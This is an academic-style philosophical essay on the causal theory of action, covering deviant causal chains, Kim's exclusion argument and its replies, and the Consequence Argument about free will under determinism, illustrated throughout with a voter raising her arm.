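The causal theory can give even this modest kind of control only if it distinguishes actions from things that merely happen to people. Davidson himself described cases in which it seems to fail. In one, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hand loosens. They cause the movement that they give him a reason to make, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this kind of causal chain deviant.

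In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The man fires intentionally but does not kill his enemy intentionally. A promising answer to such cases is that a result is intentional only if events roughly follow the agent's plan, and the stampede was not part of this man's plan. The climber's case is harder, because the causal chain goes wrong between his mind and his hand, before he has done anything.

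One proposal is that an intention must directly cause the action, with no attack of nervousness in between. But every intention to move a hand works through a series of events in nerves and muscles, so the proposal needs a way to distinguish acceptable intermediate steps from unacceptable ones.

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop developed different forms of another proposal, that the movement must be sensitive to what the agent needs to do. The climber's hand would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realised that a safety latch still held the rope to his hips. By contrast, if a colleague leaned across the voter, she would steer her arm past him as she raised it, and if the chair withdrew the motion, she would lower her arm.

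Harry Frankfurt proposed that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, explains this with Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. Guidance of this kind need not involve doing anything. If it did, guiding would itself be another action, and explaining action in terms of guidance would be circular.

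Di Nucci uses guidance to argue against the causal theory. The climber's case troubles us because he has lost control. If action requires control, then having the right mental causes cannot be enough to make a movement an action.

This is a good objection to a theory that covers only what happens before a movement. But a causal theorist can say, as Kieran Setiya does, that the desire or intention keeps guiding the movement after it begins. Guidance also needs a target, because an adjustment corrects a movement only if the movement has a goal. The voter's intention to vote is the obvious source of that target. Frankfurt's idea therefore works better as an improvement to the causal theory than as a replacement for it.

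Even the improved theory may not be a complete definition. In *Agency and Alienation*, the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby imagines a neuroscientist who intervenes between a person's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up. If the scientist matches the movement to every change in the person's intention, the arm responds to that intention, but the scientist seems to be the one moving it. A causal theorist could exclude causal chains that pass through another person's decisions, or treat a perfectly reliable scientist as a kind of artificial nerve. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify the right sort of causal chain. Even if he was right, Ryle's regress does not return, because none of these repairs adds another act of will.

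### Reasons as goals instead of causes

Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes can take deviant chains as a sign that the causal theory is misguided. A. I. Melden had argued earlier that causes must be logically independent of their effects, but that nobody can intentionally signal a turn without wanting or intending to signal it. Davidson convincingly replied that a logical link between two descriptions does not prevent one event from causing another. By definition, only exposure to the sun can cause sunburn, but the sun is still a separate thing that causes it.

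Scott Sehon and George Wilson offer a stronger argument. They hold that a reason explains an action by giving its goal, and that such explanations do not reduce to causal ones. The voter raised her arm in order to support the motion. The climber's wish to be rid of his partner made his hand open, but it did not open in order to drop him. Someone who holds this view can therefore say that the climber did not act, without having to say which causal chains make a movement an action.

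Elizabeth Anscombe's account of practical knowledge suggests another way to distinguish the two cases. The voter doesn't have to watch her arm to know that she is voting, while the climber discovers that his hand has opened.

Defenders of goals also have an answer to Davidson's Challenge. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, health was her reason. They hold that these facts depend on the purposes in her action, not on causal relations between her mental states and her movements.

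The test does not always work. Suppose Larry went to Gus only for a haircut, but would have gone for the cream soda if he had not wanted one. It is then false that he would have stayed at home without the desire for a haircut, even though the haircut was his only reason for going. Attempts to define causation by such conditionals have similar trouble with backup causes, so this does not refute the goal-based view. But its defenders still need to explain what made the haircut his actual reason, and the simplest answer is still that wanting it caused him to go. Davidson also accepted that a reason, unlike an ordinary cause, shows what the person saw in favour of the action. A goal can therefore explain the voter's movement while her desire for that goal helps to cause it.

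### The disappearing agent

If desires, beliefs and intentions cause the voter's arm to rise, the voter may seem to have nothing left to do. Philosophers usually call this the problem of the disappearing agent. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* describes it as the charge that a person is only "an arena in which mental and physical events take place" and has no active role in her own movements.

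David Velleman raised a version of this question in 1992. People sometimes disown the motives that move them, as when someone says that her resentment was speaking. Suppose the voter supported the motion only because she resented its main opponent, and she disowns this motive. A desire and a belief still caused her arm to rise, so the causal theory counts the vote as her action, but Velleman thinks she did not fully take part in it. A person could disown any ordinary motive, so taking part in an action cannot simply mean being moved by one.

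Frankfurt suggested that a person makes a motive her own by wanting it to move her. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this second desire is only another desire. If she can disown it too, she seems to need a third desire to support the second, and the regress may start again.

Velleman proposes a motive that nobody can disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If the voter asks whether to be moved by that desire, she is already looking for a reason, so the desire is already moving her. Velleman thinks it plays the role we assign to the agent when it adds its force to whichever motives she finds best supported. In later work, as Ward explains, Velleman describes an agent as a system driven to act in ways that make sense to itself.

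Mele replies that the agent is the human being. No desire could be the agent, he argues, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do not. He also distinguishes taking part badly in an action from not taking part in it. This seems right about the resentful vote, which the chair would count like any other. Velleman has described something valuable that the vote lacked, but the causal theory was meant to explain acting intentionally, not acting at one's best.

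Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, makes the more fundamental objection that the causal theory explains the wrong thing, so adding further mental states to it will never restore the agent's role. In one of her examples, a woman who wants revenge on a show's producer might spoil the show by drugging the leading performer's drink or by not turning up. Her desire for revenge explains what she did in either case, but if she doesn't turn up, there may be no bodily movement for that desire to have caused. Similarly, a committee member can abstain by leaving her hand on the table. Hornsby concludes that we are explaining why a person did something, not why a movement occurred, though she accepts that such explanations are causal.

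The abstention is a problem for the definition of an action as a bodily movement. A causal theorist can say that the member's intention is why her hand stayed where it was, but only by giving up that definition. The example less clearly casts doubt on the causal theory's account of the voter, since she did make a movement that the theory can explain.

In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby also imagines Jane, who receives a detailed account of the electrical and chemical events involved when someone moves his arm. The account does not mention the person in whom these events occur. Jane can understand from it how the arm comes to move, but cannot find anyone moving it. Hornsby thinks we should start instead with a person who has the capacity to raise her arm. She raises it intentionally when she tries to and, in trying, exercises that capacity, so that her arm rises because she tries. Hornsby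 admits that this is circular as a definition, but does not think a definition in other terms is needed.

Jane's difficulty may come from how the events are described to her, not from anything missing among them. Someone who read a list of everything each member did at a committee meeting might not realise that the committee had passed a motion, even though it did so entirely through what its members did. Hornsby would deny that the events inside a person add up to her action in the same way. Hornsby's examples show that a list of those events can leave the person out, but they don't show that the person must be something more than what the list describes.

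## If neurons move the arm, does the decision do anything?

Even if Hornsby's objections fail, the causal theory of action still assumes that mental states cause movements. The exclusion worry, which Jaegwon Kim developed into a precise argument, challenges that assumption.

### Kim's argument

Kim aimed the argument at non-reductive physicalism, the view that the mental supervenes on the physical without being identical to it. Applied to the voter, the argument has four premises.

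1. Mental efficacy: her decision caused her arm to rise.
2. Distinctness: her decision depends on the state of her neurons but is not identical to it.
3. Closure: her arm's rising had a sufficient physical cause, namely that neural state.
4. Exclusion: an effect with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two separate causes overdetermine it, and deliberate movements are not systematically overdetermined.

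The premises cannot all be true, because the first three give the movement a second cause of the kind that premise 4 rules out.

If two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, the death is overdetermined. This can happen occasionally, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if every deliberate movement were overdetermined in the same way.

*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim was confident that there are mental causes, so he gave up non-reductive physicalism rather than conclude that decisions do nothing. But a philosopher who is more confident that mental states are distinct from physical states can use the same premises to argue for epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause mental states and mental states cause nothing physical.

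### "My brain made me do it"

List and Menzies change the argument's first premise so that it targets free will. The new premise is that an action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it. Combined with distinctness, closure and exclusion, this implies that no action is free. They think this reasoning lies behind much popular scepticism about free will, such as Sam Harris's remark that his choice of coffee over tea was "made for me by events in my brain".

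They also give a version of the argument that does not need closure. Suppose that a cause must be sufficient for its effect. If the voter's decision was sufficient for the movement, so was the neural state, because the neural state guarantees the decision and the decision guarantees the movement. Exclusion then rules out the decision as a cause, as before. So if the decision supervenes on the neural state and causes must be sufficient, doubting that physics is complete is not enough to show that the decision caused the movement.

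### Identity

The simplest reply is Kim's own. If the decision just is the neural event, nothing is left to compete with the neurons.

Multiple realisation is an obstacle to identifying mental properties with physical ones. Kim and others answer that one mental word can cover several properties, so that pain in humans and pain in octopuses are different properties, each identical to its own physical state. Pain is then no longer a single kind of thing. The problem may be worse for decisions, because even the voter's own brain can realise the same decision in different ways. If each way is a different property, she and her colleague share no property that explains why both their arms went up.

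John Heil and David Robb try to avoid this cost by distinguishing types of property from their instances. The voter's instance of deciding could be identical to her instance of a neural pattern, while her colleague's decision is a different instance of the same mental type. Critics reply that the original question returns, because an instance that is both mental and physical might still move the arm only because it is physical, as the soprano's note breaks the glass only because of its acoustics.

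### Inheritance

Other replies treat the decision as distinct from the neurons but so closely tied to them that it shares their causal powers. Stephen Yablo compares mental states to colours. Crimson is a specific way of being red, and nobody thinks that a thing's redness and its crimson colour compete to cause its effects. Sydney Shoemaker proposes that a mental state's powers are a subset of those of the state that realises it. The voter's neural state can do everything her decision can, including raising her arm, and can also do more specific things, such as producing a particular trace on a recording device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation draws a comparison with parts and wholes. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both he and his foot hurt her, and the two causes don't compete.

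These replies are incomplete without an explanation of how the neural state and the decision are related. The colour comparison may not provide one, because anything crimson is red in every possible world, whereas many physicalists think that a neural state guarantees a decision only in worlds physically like ours.

On the inheritance view, the decision also has no effects beyond those of the neural state. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accept a version of this, holding that physical properties produce the behaviour and mental properties are relevant to explaining it. A physicalist has little reason to demand that the decision add something to the physical causes, because that demand conflicts with closure.

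### Autonomy

According to autonomy replies, the decision and the neural state explain different things. The exact pattern of neural activity explains why the voter's arm rose along this path and at this speed. Her decision explains why she made a more general kind of movement, one that signals support for the motion. She could also have signaled support by raising her arm more slowly or by raising the other one.

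The general feature now seems to have two causes, the decision and the neural pattern. The neural pattern produces the exact movement, and an arm that moves in exactly that way has to go up. So the neural pattern indirectly produces the feature that the decision was supposed to explain.

Defenders can say that this double causation is harmless. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* uses "conciliationists" for philosophers, such as Karen Bennett and Barry Loewer, who accept both the mental state and its physical realiser as causes. The assassins could have fired separately, so it makes sense to ask what one shot would have done without the other. But the neural state cannot occur without the decision it realises, so it is no coincidence that both are present. This is a good reply, but it directly weakens premise 4 and leaves less need to divide the effect between two causes.

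### Would exclusion remove biology and geology too?

Geological, biological and meteorological properties also depend on physical states that could have been different in detail. For example, the molecules of a glacier that carves a valley could have been arranged in many other ways. If the exclusion argument implies that decisions have no effects, it seems to imply that glaciers have none either. Jerry Fodor and Lynne Rudder Baker take this as a sign that the argument is mistaken, since glaciers clearly carve valleys.

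Kim answered that the main question is how mental properties can be causes, not whether they are. The glacier example shows that many other things need the same explanation, but doesn't provide it. Louise Antony goes further and says that the causal claims of the special sciences (those other than basic physics) are open to challenge.

Kim's answer is fair, but the generalisation causes more trouble for the slogan "my brain made me do it". In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) argues that the problem arises for every science above the most complete physical account. Neurons are made of molecules, and the same firing pattern can occur with the molecules arranged differently. The reasoning that rules out decisions as causes because neurons move the arm would therefore also rule out neurons, because molecules move it. Ned Block adds that if physics has no lowest level, the reasoning leaves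 no causes at any level. A sceptic therefore cannot use the argument to credit the voter's brain instead of the voter.

### Causes that make a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), offer the explanation that Kim asked for. They reject premise 4 by distinguishing a sufficient condition from a cause. On their account, *C* is a cause of *E* if *C* makes a difference to *E*, which requires two conditionals to be true:

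- If *C* were present, *E* would be present.
- If *C* were absent, *E* would be absent.

Following David Lewis, they evaluate each conditional by considering the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Unlike Lewis, they always include some situations that differ slightly from the actual one. Otherwise the first conditional would be true of any two things that occurred.

The first conditional rules out causes that are too general, and the second rules out causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. "A dose above 50 milligrams" fails the first test, because a dose of 100 would not have worked. "A dose of exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because a dose of 200 would have worked too. "A dose of at least 150 milligrams" passes both.

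Sufficiency alone is a poor guide to causes. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to become pregnant, but the pill makes no difference. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, the exact arrangement of the molecules is enough to crack it, but a slightly different arrangement would have cracked it too, so it was the boiling that made the difference.

Let *I* be the voter's intention to raise her arm, which she formed when she decided. Suppose that any of three neural states, N1, N2 or N3, can realise *I*, and that on this occasion N1 does.

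| Candidate cause | If it were present | If it were absent |
|---|---|---|
| Intention *I* | The arm rises, whichever of the three states realises *I* | The arm stays down |
| Neural state N1 | The arm rises | N2 occurs instead, so she still has *I* and the arm still rises |

The intention passes both tests, but N1 fails the second. N1 was sufficient for the movement, so closure still holds, but the intention made the difference. If causes are difference-makers, premise 4 is false.

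Real brains seem to have this structure. List and Menzies take an example from the philosopher James Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology recorded individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for something. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Very different sequences of impulses can produce the same average rate, so many detailed patterns can encode the same intention.

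The experiment also shows a limit of the reply, because an average firing rate is itself a neural property. If a certain set of rates occurs in all and only the relevantly similar situations in which the monkey intends to reach for a target, those rates pass both tests too. List and Menzies suggest that a mental difference-maker may exclude any underlying physical one, but their argument excludes only realisers as detailed as N1. This does not help the sceptic much, because if the average rates and the intention both make a difference, the brain's involvement is no reason to deny that the intention makes one.

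### When the verdict reverses

Sometimes a particular neural state, rather than the intention, makes the difference to whether the arm rises. Suppose an injury has left the voter with a nerve pathway that carries the signal to her arm only when N1 occurs. N2 and N3 are still ways of intending to raise her arm, but with either of them it stays on the table. It is then false that her arm would rise if she had the intention, because in some very similar situations N2 realises the intention. But her arm would rise with N1 and stay down without it, so N1 makes the difference.

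Yablo's example of a trained pigeon that pecks at a crimson target has the same structure. If the pigeon pecks at anything red, the target's being red makes the difference. If it pecks only at crimson, the target's being crimson does.

Both candidates can also pass. Suppose that the injured voter's brain is so stable that, in every situation close to the actual one, N1 realises her intention. Only a larger disturbance would have produced N2 instead. Within the closest situations her intention reliably raises her arm, so it passes the first test, and N1 still passes the second. List and Menzies prove the general condition. An intention and its realiser both make a difference exactly when the arm

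- rises in all the closest situations with the intention,
- stays down in all the closest situations without it, and
- stays down in those of the closest situations without the realiser in which the intention is still present.

Whether a mental state, a neural state or both cause a movement is therefore an empirical question about the system concerned. For an ordinary, uninjured voter, the evidence favours the intention over any exact firing pattern, because people could not reliably raise an arm if it rose only when every neuron fired on a precise schedule. List later uses the same approach for AI systems.

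### Production and the blue disc

Kim would not have accepted this as a refutation. He held that a cause produces its effect, and he thought production was a stronger relation than dependence. A critic can add that the arm's movement depends on the decision only because the decision depends on the neurons that produce the movement.

List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production clearly, and that scientists look for difference-makers when they run controlled trials. The second point is stronger, since a notion can be useful without a definition. Production also may not favour the physicist's account in the way Kim needs because, as Weslake notes, it is an open question whether the most basic physical theories describe causes at all. If the question is whether the voter's arm did what she decided, dependence seems to be the relevant relation, because she wants an arm that would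 have stayed down if she had decided against the motion.

Jäger (2021) raises a different objection in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, accepting difference-making but arguing that the test for it is too easy to pass. In Jäger's example, the only targets available are a crimson disc and a blue one. The experimenters show the pigeon the crimson disc, and it pecks. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. Being crimson therefore passes both parts of the test, although the exact shade was as irrelevant as before.

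The same could happen to a voter who is torn. Suppose that without N1, her brain would have gone into a state that realised a decision to abstain. Her arm would then have stayed down, so N1 counts as a cause alongside her intention.

Jäger repairs this by asking whether the effect *required* the more specific factor. If something that N1 guarantees, such as the intention, had occurred without N1 and the arm would still have risen, then N1 was not required. This holds in the torn voter's case, so the test excludes N1. The test needs a restriction on artificial conditions such as "red or with a worm attached". A red disc satisfies that condition, but so does a blue disc with a worm on it, which would also make the pigeon peck. Without the restriction, redness would not be required either.

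On the repaired account, a version of the exclusion principle is true, since a state and its realiser never both cause the same effect. But in cases like the voter's, the principle rules out the realiser as a cause. Jäger accepts that some physical effects then have no microphysical cause. This is compatible with closure as premise 3 states it, because the microphysical state can still be sufficient for the effect without causing it.

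### Can anyone change the decision alone?

Woodward's own theory, interventionism, defines causes in terms of ideal experiments. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while other relevant factors stay fixed. The intervention must affect *Y* only through *X*, and must not be correlated with causes of *Y* that work by another route. Suppose a colleague whispers an argument that changes the voter's mind, and her arm stays down. For this to test whether her decision affects her arm, the whisper must not also have startled her, and nobody can have taken hold of her sleeve whenever the colleague whispered.

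Michael Baumgartner objected that no such intervention on a decision is possible. If the decision supervenes on a neural state, the whisper cannot change the decision without changing that neural state, which also affects the arm. The whisper therefore affects the arm by a route that bypasses the decision, so by Woodward's definition it is not an intervention on the decision. Nobody can change the decision while holding its physical base fixed, so the theory implies that the decision causes nothing.

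Weslake replies by amending the definition. Interventionists represent causes with models, which are sets of variables and equations describing how each variable responds to the others. They already require that a model's variables can, in principle, be set independently. The decision and its neural base cannot be, so they cannot appear in the same model. Under Weslake's amended definition, an intervention on the decision must have no route to the arm that bypasses the decision in any model containing the intervention, the decision and the movement. A hand on the sleeve would still spoil the experiment, because it can appear in such a model. The neural base does not spoil it, because no model that contains the decision can also contain its neural base.

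Scientific practice supports the amendment. An engineer testing whether the pressure of a gas bursts a container does not try to vary the pressure while keeping every molecule's motion the same. If that control were necessary, no experiment could show that pressure matters. Weslake adds that any variable has others logically tied to it, so a rule that every related variable must stay fixed would leave no causes.

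The amended theory still gives a Cartesian soul no role in moving the body. Someone could in principle vary a soul's decisions independently of the brain, so one model could include both. Given closure, the soul's decisions would again add nothing to the brain's effect on the body.

### Decisions that depend on the world outside

This reply assumes that the neural state that moves the arm also guarantees the decision. Many non-reductive physicalists deny this because they think what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry compares a thought to a coin in a vending machine. Whether the coin is a genuine quarter depends on where it was minted, but the machine responds only to its size, weight and other intrinsic features. Similarly, a voter in a different committee might have exactly the same brain state but have decided to support a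 different motion, and her arm would go up in the same way.

If so, the decision and the brain state can appear in the same model. Someone could change the voter's surroundings so that her decision is about a different motion, while leaving her brain as it is. Her arm's movement would not change, so in that model her decision has no effect.

Weslake replies from within interventionism that a second model can include the surroundings and leave out the brain state. With the surroundings fixed, her decision can change only if her brain changes, so her arm's movement can change too. Under Woodward's theory, something is a cause if it is a cause in at least one suitable model, so the decision is a cause.

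Weslake seems right that this result exposes a weakness in interventionism. The second model gives the decision an effect by omitting the factor that made the decision seem to have no effect in the first. A physicalist could answer that the voter's intention to raise her arm depends closely enough on her brain to avoid the problem, although the intention's being about this particular motion does not. The decision would then still be a cause of the movement, but it would remain open whether the decision's full meaning helped cause it.

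### Letting the brain state leave the decision open

*Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2024) develops Baumgartner's objection into an argument that assumes only that decisions are distinct from neural states and supervene on them. The argument doesn't need closure or a ban on overdetermination, and it follows the rule that the variables in a model must be independently adjustable.

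1. Suppose that the voter's decision causes her arm to rise. Some suitable model then contains the decision and the movement.
2. Replace the decision in that model with its neural base. The new model is also suitable, and in it the neural base causes the movement.
3. Any intervention on the decision is a cause of the decision. By the same kind of replacement, it is also a cause of the neural base.
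4. The intervention therefore affects the arm by two routes, one through the decision and one through the neural base.
5. An intervention on the decision must not change any cause of the movement on another route. So it was not an intervention, and the supposition in step 1 contradicts itself.

The rule about independent variables does not block the argument, because the argument never puts the decision and its neural base in the same model. Weslake's amendment does block it, by excluding routes that cannot appear in a model with the decision. Baumgartner also objects that if the definition is relaxed, no experiment could show whether the decision, the neural base or both had changed the arm. This is a serious problem if the two are competing causes, but if the decision depends wholly on the neural base, as physicalists think, there may be no further fact for an experiment to find.

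Gebharter and Sekatskaya propose instead that a physical state might fix only the probabilities of mental states. In their illustration, a mental state has a probability of 0.75 given one physical state, 0.5 given a second, 0.25 given a third and zero given a fourth. Under any of the first three, a different mental state is also possible. Someone could then, in principle, change the voter's decision without changing her brain state, and the second route would disappear. They point out that philosophers once thought causes must guarantee their effects but now widely accept causes that only change the probabilities of their effects. They suggest that supervenience could be weakened in the same way.

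The comparison shows that the idea is coherent, but accepting it means giving up supervenience as physicalists usually understand it, which is a major concession. If changing the decision while the brain state stayed fixed also changed what the arm did, the decision would alter the odds set by the physical state, and closure would be false. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept that their view requires either giving up closure or keeping it and letting decisions affect only other mental states. In the second case, the voter's decision might lead her to feel relieved but could not raise her arm. Weslake's amendment is a much smaller change, since it keeps both closure and ordinary supervenience and alters only what an experimenter has to hold fixed.

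## Could a determined agent have done otherwise?

If a cause is whatever makes the difference to its effect, the voter's decision can cause her arm to rise even though neurons carry out every step. But this account of causation doesn't address fixity, the worry that in a deterministic world she could not have decided otherwise.

### The Consequence Argument

Peter van Inwagen gave this worry its standard form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, the voter's act is a consequence of the laws of nature and the state of the world long before her birth. She has no say in either, and van Inwagen concluded that she therefore has no say in their consequences, including her vote.

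The argument does not claim that the vote was logically necessary, since the world could have begun differently or had other laws. It needs a principle by which the lack of a choice passes from the past and the laws to whatever they entail. Van Inwagen wrote N*p* for "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". With □*p* for "*p* is logically necessary", he proposed two rules:

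- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Alpha means that nobody has a choice about a logical truth. Beta also seems right in ordinary cases. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun will burn out, and nobody has a choice about whether life on Earth will end if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on Earth will end.

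Let *P*₀ be a complete description of the world at some time before there were people, *L* the conjunction of all the laws, and *P* the truth that the voter raises her arm. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out the derivation in seven lines:

1. □((*P*₀ & *L*) → *P*), from determinism.
2. □(*P*₀ → (*L* → *P*)), which is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(*P*₀ → (*L* → *P*)), from line 2 by alpha.
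4. N*P*₀, a premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(*L* → *P*), from lines 3 and 4 by beta.
6. N*L*, a premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N*P*, from lines 5 and 6 by beta.

*P* could be any truth, so if the proof works for this vote, it works for everything anyone has ever done.

### The coin that nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that alpha and beta together have the unwelcome result that N*p* and N*q* imply N(*p* & *q*). Because *p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*)) is a logical truth, alpha allows us to put N in front of it, and two uses of beta then produce N(*p* & *q*).

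Suppose someone could have tossed a coin but didn't. Let *p* be "the coin does not land heads" and *q* be "the coin does not land tails". Nobody could have chosen to make the coin land heads, so N*p* is true, and N*q* is true for the same reason. But N(*p* & *q*) is false, because tossing the coin would have made one of them false. Alpha is very hard to doubt, so beta seems to be invalid.

The example works only if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. If it would have landed heads, then someone could have made *p* false just by tossing it. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) shows that beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, on which either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true.

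Van Inwagen changed what the operator means. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth *might* have been false. A coin might land heads if tossed, so "the coin does not land heads" is not untouchable, and the counterexample no longer works. Michael Huemer gives an equivalent definition that is easier to use, on which *p* is untouchable if it is true and would still be true whatever anyone did, among the things they are able to do.

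With this definition, Hausmann proves beta from standard principles about "would" conditionals. If *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" would both still be true whatever anyone did, then so would *q*. The proof does not depend on any particular account of ability, so compatibilists who think the voter could have abstained have to reject a premise. They must say that she was able to do something and that, if she had done it, the past or the laws would have been different.

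### Would have, if she had chosen to

Compatibilists have long had an account of "able" on which this is true, called the conditional analysis. G. E. Moore suggested in *Ethics* (1912) that "she could have acted otherwise" may just mean "she would have acted otherwise, if she had chosen to". If the voter had chosen to abstain, her arm would have stayed on the table. That conditional can be true even if the past and the laws entailed that she would choose to support the motion.

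The analysis captures much of what people want to know when they ask whether somebody could have done something. It distinguishes the voter from a colleague whose arm is strapped to his chair, because the colleague's arm would have stayed put whatever he chose.

Keith Lehrer raised the best-known objection to the conditional analysis in 1968. A man is offered a bowl of small red sweets. They remind him of drops of blood, and his pathological aversion to them makes him unable to choose to take one. Nothing is wrong with his hand, so if he had chosen to take a sweet, he would have. The analysis therefore implies that he could have taken one, when plainly he couldn't.

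One repair is to add that the person could also have *chosen* otherwise. But if "could have chosen" means "would have chosen, if she had chosen to choose", the analysis faces the same kind of regress that Ryle raised against volitions.

More recent compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith, compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile, even if determinism is true. The voter likewise has a general capacity to weigh reasons and choose accordingly, even when she doesn't use it to abstain. The man with the aversion lacks this capacity when it comes to red sweets. This is a better account of what is wrong with him, but incompatibilists already accept that the voter had a general capacity to abstain. The Consequence Argument is about whether she could have exercised it on that occasion, given the actual past and laws of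 nature.

### Breaking a law and acting so that a law would have been broken

In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), David Lewis challenges the premise about the laws. Suppose determinism is true and the voter raises her arm. Lewis held that if she had kept it down, the distant past would have been the same, but shortly before her decision a small event would have occurred that the actual laws rule out, perhaps in a few of her neurons. He called such an event a miracle, though only by the standards of the actual laws. In that situation, those laws would have had an exception and so would not have been laws.

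This sounds like an absurd power, but Lewis distinguished two claims:

- **The strong claim:** she was able to break a law, meaning that her act would itself have been a law-breaking event or would have caused one.
- **The weak claim:** she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken.

Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have the strong ability, which nobody has. Lewis thought the voter needs only the weak one. If she had kept her arm down, the miracle would have come before her decision, and she would not have caused it.

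The premise that nobody has a choice about the laws is therefore ambiguous. If it denies only the strong ability, it is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it also denies the weak ability, the argument is valid, but Lewis saw no reason to accept the premise. Van Inwagen used "could have rendered false" as a technical term for the relevant ability, and Lewis thought the test was "whether we can give it any meaning that would meet his needs" (quoted in Hausmann).

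Helen Beebee objected in 2003 that nothing in Lewis's account guarantees that the miracle would come before the decision. If the decision to abstain would itself have been the miracle, the voter needed the strong ability after all. Lewis could reply that the miracle would have had to come a little before the decision, but he needs a reason why this must always happen.

Other incompatibilists deny that even the weak ability is possible. Carl Ginet holds that we can only add to the actual past, in keeping with the actual laws. On that view, the voter could have abstained only if abstaining was possible given exactly that past and those laws. Lewis has shown that this is a substantial claim about abilities and that it gets no support from the obvious fact that nobody can throw stones faster than light, but he has not refuted it.

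### Tea or coffee

A third way to keep alternatives is to say that "possible" means something different for agents than for particles. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List rejects the conditional analysis because he thinks it weakens the notion of free will. He accepts that a free agent must really be able to take more than one course of action, but argues that determinism in physics doesn't rule this out.

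Suppose the voter is choosing a drink before the meeting. Any of four detailed physical states, *m*₁ to *m*₄, could realise the same psychological history and the same current state of deliberating. A deterministic rule gives each physical state exactly one successor.

| Physical state at 9:00 | Physical state at 9:01 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ | *t*₁ | Deliberates, then chooses tea |
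| *m*₂ | *t*₂ | Deliberates, then chooses tea |
| *m*₃ | *c*₁ | Deliberates, then chooses coffee |
| *m*₄ | *c*₂ | Deliberates, then chooses coffee |

No physical state has two possible futures, but the state of deliberating does, because it can lead to tea or to coffee. In general, let *f* be the rule that takes each physical state to its successor, and let *g* assign each physical state to the psychological state it realises. In a two-step model like this one, the psychological level is deterministic only if

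*g*(*x*) = *g*(*y*) implies *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*y*)).

States *m*₁ and *m*₃ break this condition because both realise deliberating, but their successors realise different choices. The psychological level still supervenes on the physical level.

A natural objection is that the second possibility only reflects our ignorance. If the voter's brain is in *m*₁, she will choose tea, and "she might choose coffee" just means that we don't know which state her brain is in.

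As it stands, this objection fails. Even if a scientist finds out that the state is *m*₁ and predicts tea with certainty, the psychological state of deliberating can still lead to either drink, and this doesn't depend on what anybody knows. List adds that the objector has only repeated that the physical level is deterministic, which List already accepts. He also denies that the most detailed level is always the one that matters. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that a world could coherently have no lowest level, with deterministic and indeterministic levels alternating forever.

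A critic can grant all this and still ask whether such a possibility is an *ability*, since the route to coffee starts at *m*₃ or *m*₄ and the voter is in neither. Birch (2020) makes this point precise in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*. List counts a future as open to an agent if it fits her psychological history so far, whatever her physical history. Birch objects that this definition assumes compatibilism, because incompatibilists think the physical past also limits what she can do.

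Birch proposes instead that a future is open to an agent only if it is also physically possible, given the physical past. This lets him rebuild the Consequence Argument across the two levels. The early state of the universe, the physical laws and the mapping from physical to psychological histories together entail that the voter chooses tea. If all three are the same in every future open to her, she does not choose coffee in any of them.

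List rejects Birch's restriction. He has said that the "can" we apply to agents is a higher-level notion, and that redefinitions of this sort lose its meaning. Birch answers that we apply the word to physical events without trouble, as when someone says that she can try to stop a virus spreading but cannot stop it mutating. Gebharter (2019) also challenges List in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*. From assumptions he takes List to be committed to, Gebharter builds a probabilistic model in which physical determinism does make it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

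List's main positive argument is that the human sciences cannot do without real options. Economists, for example, distinguish the options a person has from those she notices, so they can't mean only the options she imagines. That is right, but in the economist's sense, coffee is an option for her if she would get it by ordering it. The conditional analysis already allows for that, so the argument doesn't establish that she has options in any stronger sense.

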